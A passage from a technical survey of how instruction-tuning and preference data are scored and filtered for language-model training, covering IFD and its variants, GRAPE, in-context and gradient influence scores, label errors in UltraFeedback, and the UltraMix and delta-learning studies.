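The 2023 formula rates A as the more difficult example, while the 2024 formula rates B as more difficult. Both formulas always give scores above 1 to the same examples. The perplexity version also tends to give higher scores to text that is predictable without the instruction. Response B has a loss of only 0.5 without the instruction, so even a perfect instruction could not bring its score below 0.61. Later papers mostly use the perplexity version, sometimes citing the 2023 paper for it, so anyone reproducing a result should check which formula the code uses.

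The 2023 method starts with a short warm-up, because a base model is poor at following instructions. Li and colleagues group the Alpaca instructions into 100 clusters, take ten examples from each, train the model on these 1,000 examples for one epoch, and use it to score the whole dataset. In their tests, a warm-up on 300 examples worked as well as a larger one. Even without a warm-up, training on the top-scoring 10% of the data beat training on all of it.

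Three people compared the model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca with the one trained on all of it, using 100 instructions. The 5% model won 49 times, tied 25 and lost 26. Its average over four benchmarks was also higher, at 52.1 against 50.2, mostly because of ARC, a set of science questions, where it scored 53.9 against 42.7. On MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, it scored lower, at 36.5 against 41.7.

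Selecting by IFD also changes the mix of tasks. In the top 5% of Alpaca, the most common verb-object pairs were "write story" and "generate story", and in the bottom 5% they were "rewrite sentence" and "edit sentence". Li and colleagues conclude that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding. But a high IFD may show only that an instruction has many acceptable answers. The words of a story are hard to predict from the instruction "write a story", while nearly all the words of the answer can be predicted from a request to fix a sentence's punctuation. Tasks with one right answer, such as translation or converting a temperature, will tend to rank low.

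Response length also affects the score, at least in the perplexity version. If an instruction reduces the total loss on a response by 12, mostly in the opening words, the score is 0.55 for a 20-token response and 0.94 for a 200-token one. A long response can thus score high because its later tokens can be predicted from its earlier ones.

The fluent false answer can get an ordinary score because the question about Australia makes "Sydney" more likely, much as it does "Canberra". Answers that barely relate to their instruction are a bigger risk, because the ranking starts just below the cut-off, so an example scoring 0.99 is ranked first even though one scoring 1.01 is discarded.

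### Smaller scoring models and token-level scores

*Superfiltering* mainly aims to reduce the computation needed to score data. Li and colleagues computed IFD with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to choose data for LLaMA2-7B. Scoring Alpaca took 8 minutes, compared with 161 when LLaMA2-7B did the scoring. The method assumes that the same instructions are difficult for weak and strong models. The two models' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 over the whole of Alpaca and about 0.8 on two other datasets.

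Selection uses only the top of the ranking, where the models agree less. The 5% of Alpaca selected with GPT-2's scores included 28% of the examples selected with LLaMA2-7B's scores, well above the 5% expected by chance but still a mostly different subset. Fine-tuning on GPT-2's subset still gave better results than fine-tuning on the full dataset, with a winning score of 1.133, compared with 1.303 for LLaMA2-7B's subset. A builder with enough compute should probably score the data with the model that will be fine-tuned on it.

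The margin also shrinks on better data. On Alpaca-GPT4, a version of the dataset with answers written by GPT-4, the model trained on GPT-2's top 5% scored 1.014 against the model trained on all the data. Human judges preferred it 49 times and the full-data model 46 times, so on this dataset the filter mainly saves training time.

Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, keep GPT-2 as the scorer but drop the tokens that tell it nothing. Once a response contains "famous scientist" and "Albert", the next token will be "Einstein" whatever the question was. For each response token, they measure how much the instruction raises its log-probability:

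$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The perplexity version of IFD is exp(−average Δ) over all tokens. Selective IFD averages only over tokens whose Δ is in the top 50% or 75% of the dataset by absolute value. For a response of four tokens with gains (Δ) of 2.0, 0.4, 0.005 and 0.005, ordinary IFD is exp(−0.60) = 0.55. Dropping the last two tokens lowers it to exp(−1.2) = 0.30, which makes the example look easier. The correction matters most when the instruction has little effect on any token. If every gain is about 0.01, ordinary IFD is 0.99, close to the best possible score. With GPT-2 as the scorer, about 22% of the response tokens in Alpaca-GPT4 have a gain between −0.01 and 0.01.

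The scores are also sensitive to wording. In one example that asks for the average of four integers, replacing "average" with "mean" made both IFD and the selective version drop sharply. Fu and colleagues therefore add small random noise to each example's token embeddings 30 times, rescoring the example each time. To select *b* examples, they take the 2*b* with the highest average score and keep the half whose scores vary least.

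Together the two changes gave small gains over plain IFD, raising the average over six benchmarks from 60.0 to 60.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 70.5 to 70.9 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Scoring took about 40 minutes instead of 12. Selective IFD gives more weight to the tokens that depend on the question, which often determine whether an answer is right or wrong, but it still measures only how predictable those tokens are.

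### Choosing the response the model finds most probable

Someone who trusts IFD looks for responses that the instruction does little to predict. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, do nearly the reverse. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to the same instruction from different models and keeps the one to which the base model gives the highest probability:

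$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{R}(x)} \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

Here *R*(*x*) is the set of candidate responses and π<sub>θ0</sub> is the base model before fine-tuning. The assumption is that pretraining gives the model broad abilities, which a small fine-tuning set in an unfamiliar style can damage.

Taken literally, the formula favours short responses, because every extra token multiplies the total by another probability below 1. A response of 50 tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of about 1 in 70,000, while one of 100 tokens at 0.85 each has a probability of about 1 in 11 million, even though the model gives each of its tokens a higher probability. A dataset builder should decide whether to divide the log-probability by length before comparing candidates.

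Zhang and colleagues first tested GRAPE on about 80,000 coding, mathematics and logic problems. They sampled solutions from several open models and removed those with invalid final answers before applying GRAPE. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 over coding and mathematics benchmarks when fine-tuned on the GRAPE subset. It averaged 38.8 when fine-tuned only on solutions from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the pool, and 31.7 with three times as many randomly chosen solutions.

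They then applied it without any correctness filter to 350,400 instructions from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 training data, each with at least two existing responses. These are the averages over the benchmarks:

| Response used for each instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
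| All candidates (1.03 million examples) | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

The paper labels the third row "Highest", but its list of baselines suggests that this is the lowest-probability row. If so, the order is the same for all three models, which is good evidence for the idea.

The proposed explanation has weaker support. If familiar responses disturb the model less, its parameters should move less when it trains on them. They did, but the distance from the starting point differed by no more than half a percent between training on the most probable responses and training on the least probable ones.

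Training data that is more familiar to a model is not always better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 36.8 with the original data to 29.4, a drop they attribute to a lack of variety. GRAPE therefore needs candidate responses from sources other than the model being trained. The candidates also need to be correct, because GRAPE would select a common misconception over an unusual true answer.

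GRAPE and IFD rest on opposite assumptions, but their evidence conflicts less than it seems to because they compare different things. The IFD papers compare different instructions, each with its own response, while GRAPE compares responses to the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues stress this difference. The best training data could combine instructions that are hard for the model with correct answers in wording to which it assigns high probability. The failure of high-perplexity selection in the IFD papers is consistent with this view. But neither team tested the combination, and using IFD to choose between two answers to the same question would often select the one that GRAPE rejects.

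### Scores based on in-context learning

A language model can pick up a task from an example in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Because it imitates fine-tuning with little compute, they can test an example by putting it in the prompt and measuring whether the model gets better at other tasks.

*One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced NUGGETS, a method that places each candidate example before every task in a fixed set and measures whether the correct answers become more probable. The more tasks an example improves, the higher its score. *Small Language Model as Data Prospector for Large Language Model* (2024) calculates that scoring Alpaca with 1,000 tasks takes about 52 million runs of the model. A good example can also score low if the tasks are unrelated to it, since even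 a good recipe is unlikely to help with a geometry problem.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, test each example only on related instructions. They retrieve its nearest neighbours by embedding, divide these into clusters, and take from each cluster the instruction that DEITA's complexity grader scores highest. For each of these probes *b*, they measure how far the probe's IFD falls when candidate *a* is in the prompt:

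$$\text{ICI}_{a \to b} = \text{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \text{IFD}(y_b \mid a, x_b)$$

The final score, weighted in-context influence (wICI), is an average that gives more weight to distant probes:

$$\text{wICI}(a) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \frac{1 - \cos(a,b)}{2}\;\text{ICI}_{a \to b}$$

*B* is the set of probes, and cos(*a*, *b*) is the cosine similarity of the two instructions' embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose the candidate lowers one probe's IFD from 0.80 to 0.65 at a similarity of 0.6, and another's from 0.70 to 0.66 at a similarity of 0.2. The weighted gains are 0.030 and 0.016, and the score is their average, 0.023.

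With 10% of the data, Han and Huang's selection beat IFD in three of four combinations of dataset and model and lost the fourth. Its narrowest win was 1.261 to 1.248 in winning score. The two scores choose very different examples. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top tenths of their rankings shared 10.1% of their members, the overlap expected by chance. The paper's abstract calls the correlation between difficulty and influence negative, but its results show positive correlations of 0.39 and 0.26, so the safer conclusion is that difficult examples are not reliably helpful.

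Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, turn the question round and ask whether a similar example helps the model with this one. Their score, the Model Instruction Weakness Value (MIWV), puts the most similar other example *C* in the prompt and measures the change in loss:

$$\text{MIWV} = L(y \mid x, C) - L(y \mid x)$$

If the loss rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the score is 0.3. Jiang and colleagues keep the highest-scoring data because they reason that a model that does worse even when given a worked example must lack the underlying ability.

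LLaMA-7B was trained on the top 1% of Alpaca by MIWV, about 520 examples. On 1,030 test instructions, it won 448 comparisons against the model trained on the full dataset and lost 297. A model trained on the top 1% by IFD won 356 and lost 426. This is a clear advantage for MIWV at a very small size, but worryingly, the score can also favor wrong answers. If two examples ask nearly the same question and one has a wrong answer, showing the model the correct example will make the wrong answer less probable. The wrong example then gets a high MIWV, and the filter keeps it.

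*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) arrives at almost the opposite rule. It starts from a small held-out set *H* that represents what the model should do well, and asks how much adding an example to the training data *D* would lower the loss on *H*. Training a model for every candidate would be impossible, but Bayes' rule allows a swap:

$$\log p(H \mid D, x, y) - \log p(H \mid D) = \log p(y \mid x, D, H) - \log p(y \mid x, D)$$

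The left side measures how much the example helps predict the held-out set, and the right side measures the reverse. The method estimates the right side by putting held-out examples in the prompt, with no extra training. A response whose loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9 therefore gets a good score, whereas MIWV would penalise the same fall if a neighbouring example caused it. The contexts differ because *H* is a chosen target and the neighbour is just another row of the dataset. Even so, the argument for preferring examples that fit with trusted data is stronger than the argument for MIWV's penalty. Substituting the right side for the left is exact only for an ideal Bayesian learner, and a false answer in *H* would favour similar false answers in the training set.

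### Response length

Response length, measured in tokens, takes the least compute of these scores because it requires a tokenizer but no model. Dataset builders keep the longest responses, assuming that they contain more information and are therefore more useful for training.

It does surprisingly well. Fu and colleagues used it as a baseline when they selected 5% of Alpaca-GPT4. The table gives their averages over eight benchmarks, and over the seven other than GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

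| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B, all eight | Without GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, all eight | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SHIRT (75% of tokens) | 47.7 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 53.3 |
| IFD with GPT-2 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 52.9 |
| DEITA | 45.5 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 52.2 |
| DS² | 45.5 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 52.2 |
| Random | 43.0 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| Full dataset | 42.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 49.0 |

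Selecting by length scores within about a point of T-SHIRT on both models and matches IFD, as expected if IFD partly measures length. It also beats both methods that pay for a proprietary model's grades, except DS² on Llama without GSM8K.

Much of the apparent gain over random selection comes from one benchmark. Qwen scored 33 on GSM8K after training on the random subset and 87 after training on the one T-SHIRT selected. The random subset probably changed how the model laid out or worked through its answers, since a few thousand general-purpose examples are unlikely to have taught it that much arithmetic. Without GSM8K, T-SHIRT's lead over random selection on Qwen shrinks from 7.8 points to 1.2.

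Scoring responses by length rewards padding as well as explanation. A response that converts 68 °F correctly and then repeats itself for three paragraphs will outrank one that stops at the answer. A model trained on such responses may learn to pad its answers, and a judge that favours long answers would not penalise the padding.

### Distance between embeddings

All the scores so far rate one example at a time, so they can fill a subset with near-copies of the same good example. Embeddings give a builder a way to prevent this. The usual rule goes down the ranking and admits a candidate *a* to the selected set *S* only if it is not too close to anything already there:

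$$\max_{s \in S} \cos\big(f(a), f(s)\big) < \tau$$

The function *f* turns a text into its embedding, and τ is the similarity threshold. With τ at 0.9, the rule skips a candidate whose similarity to a selected example is 0.93, however high its quality score. DS² instead gives each example a diversity score, based on its average similarity to its nearest neighbours, and combines that score with the corrected grade.

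Selecting for diversity assumes that a second example of the same kind teaches less than the first. Diversity alone is not enough to choose data. When Li and colleagues clustered Alpaca by embedding and sampled from the clusters, the 5% subset had a winning score of 0.927, against 0.936 for a random subset. A random sample of a varied dataset is already varied, which may explain the result. Diversity is more useful as a constraint when selecting data by another score. When Han and Huang removed the similarity rule from their method, the winning score for Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca-GPT4 dropped from 1.215 to 1.155, and scores also fell in their other three settings.

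Han and Huang embed only the instruction, so the rule does not use the response. If the dataset contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the rule keeps whichever ranks first. Garbled text may count as diverse because it resembles nothing else in the dataset.

### Gradient-based influence

Gradients give the most direct estimate of what an example would do in training. The gradient of the loss on an example shows which way training would push the model's parameters. If a training example *z* and a validation example *v* push in similar directions, a small step on *z* should also reduce the loss on *v*:

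$$L(v;\, \theta - \eta \nabla L(z)) \approx L(v;\, \theta) - \eta\, \nabla L(v) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

where η is the size of the step. LESS, which Xia and colleagues published in 2024, builds a selection method on this idea. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a builder first trains a small set of added parameters on part of the data for several epochs and saves a checkpoint after each. At every checkpoint, the builder computes gradients for all training and validation examples. The influence of *z* on *v* is the cosine similarity of their gradients, combined across checkpoints, and the examples with the highest influence form the training set.

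With four checkpoints, LESS needs about twelve times as much computation per example as GRAPE, plus the initial training. GRAPE runs each example through the model once, while LESS computes a gradient for each example at every checkpoint, and each gradient takes about three times as much computation as a single run.

The builder can aim at a particular ability by choosing validation examples that show it. A validation set of short factual answers will favour other short factual answers, and it may do nothing for dialogue. False answers can also score well. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has nearly the same form as a correct answer about the capital of France, so much of its gradient may point the same way, towards answering briefly in a full sentence. The part of the gradient that teaches the wrong city lowers the score only if some validation example depends on that fact.

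## Checking and scoring preference pairs

A preference pair can teach a model the wrong preference even if both responses are sound, because the label may mark the worse response as the better one. A dataset builder therefore has to check whether the responses are ranked correctly and how much they differ, as well as the quality of each response.

### From several responses to one pair

Most synthetic pairs start with one prompt and several responses, which come from different models or from sampling one model repeatedly. A model judge or reward model scores each response, and a fixed rule uses the scores to pick one chosen and one rejected response. The rule may choose the highest-scoring response and reject either the lowest-scoring one or a random one of the others.

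UltraFeedback set the pattern for later datasets. Cui and colleagues collected four responses to each prompt, using four different models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Dataset builders could therefore make pairs from either the mean of the four ratings or the overall score. Hugging Face used the overall score for its widely used version, taking the top-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

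In late 2023, staff at the data company Argilla were reading through these pairs and noticed chosen responses that GPT-4 had harshly criticised. A processing error had turned some overall scores of 1 into 10. With invented scores, the effect looks like this:

| Response | Mean of four ratings | Overall score GPT-4 gave | Overall score in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.50 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 4.00 | 7 | 7 |
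| C | 3.25 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 1.25 | 1 | 10 |

Hugging Face's rule would label D, the worst response, as chosen. Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the mean ratings, which did not have this error. Cui and colleagues then corrected the dataset. They changed a 10 to a 1 where the mean rating was 2 or lower, kept it where the mean was above 4, and rescored the cases in between. Only about 2,600 of some 256,000 responses had a 10, but a rule that picks the highest of four scores will almost always pick a response with a false 10.

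Some labels remained arbitrary after the correction. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that GPT-4 sometimes gave the chosen and rejected responses the same score.

### What a flipped label teaches

Take the pair in which one response converts 68 °F to 20 °C and the other stops halfway, at 36. Partway through DPO training, the log-probability of the complete answer has risen by 10 more than that of the unfinished one. With β at 0.1, the number inside the logistic function is 1 if the complete answer is the chosen one and −1 if someone has flipped the label:

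$$-\log \sigma(1) = 0.31 \qquad\qquad -\log \sigma(-1) = 1.31$$

The flipped pair makes the complete answer less likely and the unfinished one more likely, so it teaches the model to stop halfway. DPO also gives it more weight than the correct pair, because it weights each pair by the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite label. As the model learns to prefer the complete answer, this weight shrinks for a correct pair and grows for a flipped one.

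| Log-ratio difference | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Weight, correct label | Weight, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The flipped pair's gradient is 2.7 times as large as the correct pair's at a difference of 10, and 20 times as large at a difference of 30.

Correctly labelled pairs of the same kind counteract the mislabelled ones. If 80% of the labels on such pairs are right and all the pairs move the same parameters, the two effects balance when σ(β × difference) = 0.8, a difference of about 14. The model still learns the right preference, but less strongly. Systematic errors do more damage. If a judge always marks the longer response as chosen, no pair in the dataset favours a shorter answer, and the model learns to write long ones.

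### Checking order and margin

A reward model can give a second opinion on each label. The builder scores both responses and subtracts:

$$m = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

The sign of this margin can be used to check the order of the pair, since a negative *m* means that the reward model scores the rejected response higher. The size of *m* shows how clear the preference is. In the usual reward-model design, a margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people would prefer the chosen response, and a margin of 0.1 to a 52% chance.

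A disagreement does not prove the label wrong, because the reward model also makes mistakes. Suppose that 85% of a dataset's labels are right, that the reward model orders 85% of pairs correctly, and that the two sets of errors are independent. The labels and the reward model then agree on

$$0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 74.5\%$$

of the pairs. Of the labels they agree on, 97% are right, so removing the rest does clean the data. But half of the removed labels are right too. The same agreement of 74.5% could also come from a dataset with perfect labels and a reward model that is right 74.5% of the time, and then every removal would be a mistake.

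The errors may also be correlated. A reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences is likely to approve labels in which GPT-4 made its usual mistakes.

### The audit behind UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues ran this check on five open datasets:

| Dataset | Size | How its pairs arose |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mixture of more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | High-scoring pairs from several public datasets |
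| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 ratings of responses from 17 models |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | Mean of human ratings |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Working code against a copy with inserted bugs |

FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored every response. Its scores matched only 70–80% of the labels in the first four datasets. They matched more often on the code pairs, where a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful paragraph. In HelpSteer, the margins between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses clustered around zero, so many of its pairs contain two responses of similar quality. The margins in TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback spread further into positive values.

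Djuhera and colleagues call the reward model independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback. Its agreement with the labels on UltraFeedback, and on the part of TuluDPO that comes from it, is therefore probably higher than an outside model's would be. The team also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork, and found a similar distribution of margins. This does not confirm the individual disagreements, because two models can produce similar distributions and still contradict the labels on different pairs. The team notes, as evidence of noisy labels, that a reward model from the UltraFeedback project predicted preferences with only 66–71% accuracy, but that figure is equally a reason to doubt reward models.

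The training results are better evidence that the disputed pairs are a problem. The team removed every pair with the wrong order, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest of each dataset. The average over 14 benchmarks rose in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. They compared each filtered dataset with the full one, not with a random subset of the same size, but removing pairs at random would be unlikely to raise the average in all ten cases.

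The team then tried to build a better mixture from all five datasets. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled each prompt's topic, difficulty and quality, where quality means how clear and specific the prompt is. The first recipe had four steps:

1. Keep pairs whose prompt is good or excellent and harder than "very easy".
2. Keep those whose chosen response has the higher reward.
3. Drop those whose chosen response falls in the lowest quarter of its dataset by reward. For code pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that code does not dominate.
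4. Remove duplicate prompts.

This left about 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO. The average score went up slightly, but the score on IFEval went down. IFEval tests whether responses obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama average | Llama IFEval | Qwen average | Qwen IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 50.09 | 72.45 | 56.55 | 68.06 |
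| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 53.96 | 80.35 | 59.56 | 78.04 |
| Quality and reward filters | 170,000 | 54.16 | 79.38 | 60.48 | 77.28 |
| With more maths and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 80.19 | 61.62 | 78.67 |
| With more instruction following (UltraMix) | 190,000 | 56.04 | 81.13 | 62.05 | 79.88 |

The filters changed the mix of tasks, including two categories that Djuhera and colleagues associate with instruction following. According to their full breakdown, information requests make up 38.3% of TuluDPO and 31.4% of the filtered mixture, while reasoning problems make up 9.1% of TuluDPO and 5.6% of the filtered mixture. A shorter table in the same paper gives much larger drops. Because the filtered mixture is also smaller, the number of information requests fell by about half, from roughly 104,500 to 53,400.

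To fix this, they added 17,000 pairs, mainly maths and code, and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs, for which they accepted prompts of average quality if the reward was high. The resulting mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and scores 2.1 points higher on Llama and 2.5 points higher on Qwen. It also beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 1.9 points on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

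The 20,000 added pairs may not explain all of the improvement over the first recipe, because the mixture changed in other ways too. TuluDPO supplied 68% of the 170,000 pairs and 81% of the 190,000, an increase of about 38,000 pairs, while the number from UltraFeedback fell from about 25,500 to 8,400. The team must therefore have replaced many pairs as well as adding some. They also revised the recipe after seeing its benchmark results and tested the new version on the same benchmarks, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated.

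Their ablations suggest that the composition of the mixture matters at least as much as the labels. Llama trained on the merged datasets scored 51.74 with only the order filter and 53.29 with only the prompt-quality filter, both below its score with unfiltered TuluDPO. Yet the order filter had raised the score to 54.94 when applied to TuluDPO alone. A version of UltraMix with the quality and task rules but no reward filter scored 52.86. So a filter that works well on a single dataset may not work as well on a merged pool.

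On HelpSteer3, a newer set of human-labelled pairs, keeping only pairs in the correct order raised both models' averages on two groups of benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.5 points, while keeping the 40% of pairs with the largest margins lowered them by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The margin filter removes more data, which may account for part of the loss.

### The chosen response and the gap

A correctly labelled pair may still do little to improve a model. Pan, Cai and colleagues tested which part of a pair matters in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). They used the Skywork reward model to rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 on different pairings. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length and averaged over three runs. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

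| Best response chosen, rejected one varies | Win rate | Worst response rejected, chosen one varies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best over high | 33.6 | Low over worst | 25.8 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | Medium over worst | 26.7 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | High over worst | 30.9 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | Best over worst | 36.5 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while making the rejected response worse added at most 2.9.

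Improving the chosen response also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the effects of response quality and gap size separately. They first kept the chosen responses and swapped only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and in another set, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate by 0.8 points. But when they held the gap at about 3.5 and raised the average reward of the chosen responses by 2.2, the win rate rose by 8.7 points.

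Another experiment used the best responses as chosen and the model's own latest outputs as rejected. DPO on these pairs reached a win rate of 37.6, and plain SFT on the chosen responses reached 35.8. Most of the benefit in this setting came from imitating good responses.

These findings rely on quality scores from a single reward model and mostly on a win rate decided by a model judge. If both models score the same style more highly, the effect of the chosen response will look larger than it is. On GSM8K, where answers are right or wrong, all seven pairings scored between 78.6 and 80.8.

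Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a consistent difference in quality between two responses can be enough to improve a model, even if both are worse than what the model already writes. They took the chosen responses from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 1.5 billion, without scoring either. After DPO on these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model matched the Tülu 3 DPO model, whose preference data had relied on much stronger models such as GPT-4o. Ettinger and colleagues later used the same idea for Olmo 3, pairing a large Qwen 3 model's responses with those of a very small one.

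A formula that Pan and colleagues derive shows how this can work. If chosen responses come from a distribution π<sub>w</sub> and rejected ones independently from π<sub>l</sub>, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Only the ratio of the two distributions enters, so the chosen responses can be poor on average as long as good answers are more common among them than among the rejected ones. Here is an invented case with β set to 1 to keep the numbers simple:

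| Kind of answer | Model before DPO | Source of chosen responses | Source of rejected responses | Ratio | Model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 20% | 8% | 2.50 | 71% |
| Fair | 30% | 40% | 32% | 1.25 | 21% |
| Bad | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 8% |

The model started better than both sources and still improved. SFT on the chosen responses would have pulled it down towards 20% good answers. Pan and colleagues say we shouldn't expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses, but under their own formula it can.

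The two sets of experiments are compatible. Pan and colleagues show that improving the chosen responses helps more than worsening the rejected ones, but their low-over-worst pairs still raised the win rate from 12.7 to 25.8. However, the chosen response has to be better than the rejected one at the skill being trained. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the low-over-worst pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 15.2 but lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5. A builder with access to a stronger model should take the chosen responses from it. Pairs from two weaker models are a reasonable substitute when one model is reliably better at the task.

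### How a pair's value depends on the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the value of a preference pair depends on the model being trained. They use gradients to estimate how much each pair affects the DPO loss on a validation set, much as LESS does for SFT examples.

They computed this for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, split the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. With the lowest-influence third, loss on unseen pairs rose and the models came to prefer the rejected responses on average. Models trained on the highest-influence third did well at first, but their loss later rose. The team concludes that these models were overfitting, because the margins of a few pairs became very large while those of many others shrank. Only the middle third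 improved results steadily, so ranking pairs by influence and taking the top of the list is risky.

Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a model with 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues replace it with two quantities that need no gradients and took five minutes:

$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta; d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}}; d), \qquad \text{IRM}(d) = \beta\,(g_w - g_l)$$

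Here ℓ is the DPO loss on pair *d*, θ is the current model, θ<sub>val</sub> is a copy trained on the validation pairs, and *g<sub>w</sub>* and *g<sub>l</sub>* are the gains in log-probability. The first quantity is large if training on the validation set makes the pair easier. The second, the implicit reward margin, is the number inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. This margin is zero for every pair before DPO begins, so the model first needs a short round of training, such as one epoch. The method keeps pairs that fall in the middle range of both quantities.

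The team compared this selection with others of the same size, 64% of the UltraFeedback training pairs. These are win rates on AlpacaEval against each model's SFT version:

| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4 | 63.9 | 67.1 |
| Random | 75.9 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| By GPT-4 score | 81.1 | 63.8 | 67.1 |
| By reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 | 70.9 |
| LossDiff and IRM | 87.1 | 71.5 | 76.0 |

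Selecting pairs with the model's own signals gave the best result for all three models. Selecting with GPT-4's scores raised Llama's result 5.2 points above the random baseline but made no real difference for Qwen, although both models had the same pool of pairs. The reward-model filter beat random selection every time, so an outside score still has some value.

Zhang and colleagues also found that different models' selections overlap only partly, and that the overlap is greater within a model family. They claim that a pair that helps one model may harm another, but partial overlap is weak evidence for this. A direct test would be to train each model on the other's selection. Even the pairs that their method discarded for Llama gave a win rate of 61 against the SFT model, so those pairs were less useful but hardly harmful overall.

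### Building pairs around a criterion

In most of these datasets, nobody planned how the two responses would differ. A chosen response may be more accurate, longer and better formatted than the rejected one, and DPO will reinforce all three. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, instead start from a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and look for pairs that differ mainly on that. Their method, CAPS, works in four steps:

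1. A model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, and models of several sizes write 20 responses to each.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2 gives every response two scores from 1 to 10. For the first score it sees the criterion, and for the second, "blind" score it judges overall quality without seeing the criterion. Each score is the median of three attempts.
3. The method splits the responses to each prompt into those that meet the criterion and those that violate it, then compares their blind scores. It keeps the prompt only if the first group is better by 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. A smaller difference suggests that the criterion doesn't matter for this prompt, and a larger one that the contrast is too obvious or a product of too few scores.
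4. From the remaining prompts, it selects pairs whose difference in quality seems to come from the criterion.

For the last step, let Δ<sub>A</sub> be the gap between the two responses on the criterion and Δ<sub>B</sub> the gap in blind quality. The attribution ratio is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

CAPS requires a ratio of at least 0.6, a blind score of at least 6 for the chosen response, and a blind gap of 1 to 5 points. It then ranks the pairs by AR × Δ<sub>B</sub>, which equals the smaller of the two gaps, so a pair ranks high only if the chosen response is clearly better by both measures.

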